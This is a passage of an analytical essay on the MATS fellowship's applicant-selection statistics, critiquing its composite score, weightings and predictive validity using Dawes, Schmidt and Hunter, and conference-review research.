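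For cohort 9.0, this is (43 × 0.0136 + 0.117)/(35 × 0.117 + 9) = 0.70/13.1, or 0.05. The expected values for cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 correspond to correlations of about 0.40 and 0.23. The true values among all applicants could be higher because of range restriction.

The formulas provide little evidence about which signals contributed most to the predictions. MATS thought the review score for research independence looked meaningful in both cohorts that had it, but didn't calculate uncertainty intervals for individual weights because the samples were too small.

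### The application composite

The composite for cohort 10.0 gives research skills a weight of 50%, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Technical execution is itself half machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Take an applicant with grades of 3 for research skills, machine learning engineering and soft skills, 2 for software engineering and 4 for mathematics. Technical execution is 1.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.9. If the applicant's earlier research was in a field adjacent to the chosen streams, MATS multiplies the research grade by 0.85, and the composite is

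0.50 × 3 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 2.9 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.74.

If MATS had called the earlier work distant instead, the score would have dropped to 2.37. That drop is more than five times as large as the drop from losing a full point in mathematics.

The composite predicted which applicants a stream would rank with an AUC of 0.82 in the whole empirical pool, but only 0.68 among those who reached stream review. MATS also divided the pool into fifths by composite:

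| Fifth of the pool | Reached stream review | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16% | 1% |
| Second | 30% | 3% |
| Third | 31% | 3% |
| Fourth | 58% | 8% |
| Highest | 100% | 29% |

From these figures, we can estimate that MATS's own screening would have given the composite an AUC of nearly 0.7 in the whole pool even if the streams had picked at random from the people who reached them.

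The lower figure, 0.68, reflects real agreement between the composite and the streams, but it doesn't show that either predicts later success. Both relied on much of the same application material. MATS also proposes showing streams a further indicator "alongside the composite", which suggests that they could already see the score. The graders and mentors could agree just as closely if they shared a mistaken idea of what makes a good researcher.

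MATS has so far checked the composite against only one outside measure, the five-hour engineering exercise. The composite predicted who would finish in the top half with an AUC of 0.44 (interval 0.32 to 0.56), slightly worse than guessing. But the sample was small and heavily selected, and the exercise tested engineering rather than research. Nobody can tell whether the composite predicts good work until MATS compares it with the ratings of cohort 10.0's fellows.

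### Why the exact weights matter so little

MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* derived the weights from the streams' choices among 480 applicants at stream review, 65 of whom were ranked.

| Grade | MATS's weight | Fitted weight | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Machine learning engineering | 0.175 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Software engineering | 0.105 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
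| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Soft skills | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| AUC for ranking | 0.674 | 0.710 | 0.675 |

Equal weights did as well as the ones MATS had chosen. The fitted weights did slightly better, but they were tested on the same people used to fit them. A rough correction suggests they would score about 0.68 on new applicants, losing most of their advantage.

Collider bias could explain why the machine learning engineering grade has a weight of zero, since most people in the sample had passed a screen that favored high grades in it. The zero weight is therefore not a good reason to drop the grade.

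Psychologists have known for decades that weights matter less than people expect. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), compared expert judgment with formulas that put every signal on the same scale and add them up, sometimes with equal weights. Three of the comparisons show the pattern, with correlations between predictions and outcomes:

| What people tried to predict | Average judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
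|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty ratings of psychology graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| First-year grades of psychology graduate students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Whether patients would get a diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The Oregon formula used only a GRE score, college grades and the selectivity of the college. Its advantage over the admissions committee is uncertain because Dawes had usable committee ratings for only 23 students, so the confidence interval for the 0.19 correlation runs from about −0.24 to 0.56. The Illinois result is more convincing, since none of the 80 judges did better than equal weights.

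Dawes explains that people are good at choosing what information to look at but bad at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded several features, and gave each case an overall severity rating. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula using the features the same doctors had coded did.

Equal weights work because different weightings of the same signals usually rank applicants similarly. Suppose two uncorrelated signals have correlations of 0.30 and 0.15 with performance. The best weights give a combined correlation of √(0.30² + 0.15²) = 0.34, and equal weights give (0.30 + 0.15)/√2 = 0.32, so a fellowship would lose little by not knowing that the first signal's correlation is twice as high.

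The program loses more by including bad signals. Adding two useless ones with the same weight would cut the correlation from 0.32 to 0.45/√4, or 0.23. The program also has to know whether each signal predicts better or worse results. It is fairly safe to assume that research experience predicts better ones, but coding scores had slightly negative correlations with mentor ratings in two of three cohorts, so their direction is less certain. Dawes also assumes that more of a signal is never worse.

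Fitted weights can predict better than equal weights when there are enough data. They clearly did in the study of patients, which had 861 cases and 11 test scores, or about 78 cases per signal. Dawes suggests a minimum of 15 or 20 cases per signal, which for nine signals means 135 to 180 fellows with complete data. MATS had about seven fellows per signal in cohort 8.0 and six in 9.0, so a simple sum of the signals it trusts would probably predict better than either fitted formula.

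Kuncel and colleagues found that experts often predicted worse than a formula even when they knew things the formula left out, as mentors might. Across 25 samples, they report average correlations of 0.44 for formulas and 0.28 for experts in predicting job performance, and 0.58 and 0.48 in predicting grades. For other academic outcomes, such as faculty evaluations and finishing a degree, the averages were nearly equal at 0.47 and 0.46. These outcomes are closer to what fellowship selectors want to predict, but the comparison rests on three studies and only 161 students for the experts. In the smallest study, with 38 students, the experts predicted much better than the formula.

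A fellowship can combine mentors' judgment with a formula by including their interview scores as one of the inputs. Kuncel and colleagues also suggest letting experts adjust a formula's result within limits and write down their reasons, so that the program can later check whether the adjustments helped.

### What one more signal adds

MATS added eight other signals or combinations to the composite and measured how much each improved its prediction of ranking. The intervals for all eight gains included zero. The coding test raised the AUC by 0.011 (−0.020 to 0.039), and the signals of motivation and involvement raised it by at most 0.028. The largest gain, 0.051 (−0.002 to 0.104), came from the first part of the research-taste test.

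The research-taste work test is a promising addition to the composite. In MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, the test had an AUC of 0.634 among the 393 people who took it, compared with 0.624 for the composite. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.03, so combining them should give an AUC of about 0.68, and MATS found 0.67. MATS concludes that no signal substantially improves on the composite, but this undersells a test that takes about an hour and predicts streams' choices as well as the rest of the application does. However, streams may have ranked people highly because they had seen the test results.

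Misuse of AI probably made the test look worse than it was. MATS flagged 24 people for it. Their average score was as high as that of the applicants in the top tier, but streams ranked only three of them.

An even simpler approach is to count how many of an applicant's signals are above the median. MATS's *D1 — Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* did this with five signals, including the composite. Streams ranked 9% of applicants with none above the median, 22% of those with three, and 67% of those with all five. The count had an AUC of 0.680, almost the same as the composite's 0.678.

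That is what Dawes would predict, but the count is flawed because half the applicants never took the taste test, and MATS counted a missing score as not above the median. The people who took it already had higher composites, and streams ranked 26% of them, compared with 11% of the others. A high count therefore partly reflects whether an applicant was eligible for a popular stream's test.

### One score for many streams

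Using a single composite assumes that roughly the same qualities matter in every stream. MATS tested this by fitting a separate formula to each of three families of streams. The table gives the factor by which the odds of being ranked were multiplied when a grade was one standard deviation higher.

| Grade | Interpretability | Dangerous-capability tests | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
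| Research skills | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Machine learning engineering | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Software engineering | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Soft skills | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The preference for mathematics among interpretability streams is large enough to take seriously. In its summary, MATS also reports that control streams weigh mathematics strongly negatively, but its table shows a small positive effect. The results for capability-test streams may be mostly noise. Their formula had an AUC of 0.67, and a formula using five useless grades would have reached about 0.62 if half of the people those streams ranked had complete grades.

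MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* reports correlations between the composite and each stream's own order that range from −0.60 to 0.88 across 25 streams, but chance could account for almost all of this spread. Most of these streams had ranked between 5 and 13 people. Chance typically moves a correlation by about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 for a list of five. If every stream agreed with the composite to the same slight extent, chance alone would give 25 correlations from lists of these lengths a standard deviation of about 0.41, and the actual figure is 0.43.

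MATS suggests giving streams an advisory score suited to their kind of research. Raising the weight on mathematics would be a reasonable start for interpretability. MATS could set the new weights in advance and test them on the next cohort, first against the streams' choices and later against mentor ratings.

### What a weak predictor is worth

In Dawes's work at Oregon, the formula's correlation with later ratings was 0.4, and the committee's was 0.2. A dean dismissed the formula because 0.4 was still low, writing, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that accounting for 16% of the variation is better than accounting for 4%, and that no one may be able to predict much of the rest.

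There is a better answer. As Schmidt and Hunter explain in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), the gain over random choice is directly proportional to the correlation, not to its square:

expected gain = correlation in the pool × average standard score of those chosen.

A standard score is the number of standard deviations above the pool's average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average standard score of the people chosen is the height of the curve at the cutoff divided by the share chosen. For the top 10%, that is 0.1755/0.10 = 1.755. Multiplying this by the signal's correlation with later performance gives how much better the chosen fellows perform, on average, than randomly chosen applicants. The gain is 0.35 standard deviations for a correlation of 0.2 and 0.70 for a correlation of 0.4.

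| Share chosen | Average standard score | Gain at 0.1 | Gain at 0.2 | Gain at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 1.755 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

If the combined signals have a correlation of 0.2 with later success, about 64% of the people chosen from the top 10% will turn out better than the average applicant. With a correlation of 0.4, about 77% will. Any individual choice is still risky, but the gain across a cohort is considerable.

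The practical value of a correlation depends on how much people's performance varies. Schmidt and Hunter report that in professional and managerial jobs, one standard deviation of performance is worth about 48% of average output. If the same held for research, the correlation of 0.2 would raise output by 17% and the correlation of 0.4 by 34%. For a cohort of 120, that would equal the output of about 20 or 40 more average people, with no extra pay or supervision.

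A new signal adds much less when a program already selects reasonably well. Raising the correlation from 0.35 to 0.38 would add only 0.05 standard deviations. The formula also assumes that the program admits people strictly in order of their scores and that everyone accepts their offer.

### Ruling people out and picking the best

A low R² doesn't imply that admissions signals can identify weak applicants but not rank strong ones. If a straight line relates a signal to performance, the signal is as informative about the top of the pool as about the bottom. MATS concludes from its formulas for mentor ratings that it can at best identify people unlikely to succeed, and that ordering the top fifth of applicants is largely guesswork. This conclusion holds only if the line flattens, so that beyond some point better applications no longer go with better work.

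MATS offers no test of the composite against mentor ratings, but its *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* tests it against the streams' choices. The analysis divides 575 applicants at stream review into tenths by composite. From the lowest tenth to the highest, streams ranked 19%, 7%, 30%, 2%, 28%, 16%, 26%, 28%, 35% and 38% of applicants.

In MATS's table, 32 of the 130 people that streams ranked, about a quarter, came from the bottom three tenths of composite scores. MATS calls the composite a strong floor and recommends rejecting everyone below the 30th or 40th percentile, but these figures contradict its claim that doing so would lose nobody with a real chance. The clearest differences are near the top, where the share ranked rises from 21% in the sixth and seventh tenths to 37% in the top two. If anything, the composite was better at ordering strong applicants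 than at ruling out weak ones.

The special pathways may explain some of the unevenness. Streams ranked 27 of the 147 applicants whom MATS had advanced through these pathways. These 27 had other strengths that the composite did not capture, which is another reason not to use the composite as a hard floor.

Conference reviewing provides better support for the claim. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) concludes that reviewing in 2014 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers". Reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers, most of which the study traced to where they later appeared.

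Range restriction explains part of that contrast. If a conference accepts the top quarter of papers, the accepted papers' scores vary only about two thirds as much as the rejected papers' scores. This narrower range would weaken a correlation but wouldn't remove it.

The same study attributes half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion, so two reviewers' scores would correlate at about 0.5. If two committees agreed to that extent and each accepted a quarter of the papers, they would share about 48% of their choices. This fits *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), which found that about half of the papers accepted in 2021 would change if the conference repeated its reviews. If the committees accepted only 10%, the overlap would fall to 32%. A selective fellowship should therefore expect that another equally competent panel would have chosen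 mostly different people. Accepting a smaller share of applicants would still raise the average quality of those chosen, as the table of gains shows.

A program's ability to rank strong applicants matters most if a few fellows produce most of the value. Suppose 1,200 people apply for 120 places, and the 60 who would do the best work matter far more than everyone else.

| How the program fills 120 places | Average gain | Top 60 admitted |
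|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | 6 |
| Signal with a correlation of 0.2 | 0.35 | 11 |
| Signal with a correlation of 0.4 | 0.70 | 19 |
| Perfect exclusion of the weaker half, then a lottery | 0.80 | 12 |

Perfectly screening out weak applicants gives the best average, but it finds far fewer of the 60 exceptional people than a signal with a correlation of 0.4 throughout the range. Even that signal misses 41 of them. These figures assume the correlation is as strong among exceptional people as among everyone else, which nobody has checked for fellowships. Mentor ratings are a poor way to check, because a scale that stops near 10 can't distinguish a very good fellow from one who changes the field.

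If value is this concentrated, adding places could help as much as improving the forecast. With the weaker signal, doubling the cohort to 240 would admit about 20 of the top 60, roughly as many as doubling the correlation would, but it would take twice as many mentors. Admitting more people to a short trial project and giving the longest support to those whose work turns out best would take fewer resources. The MATS extension already allows a second selection like this, but it is not very selective, since about three quarters of fellows continue.
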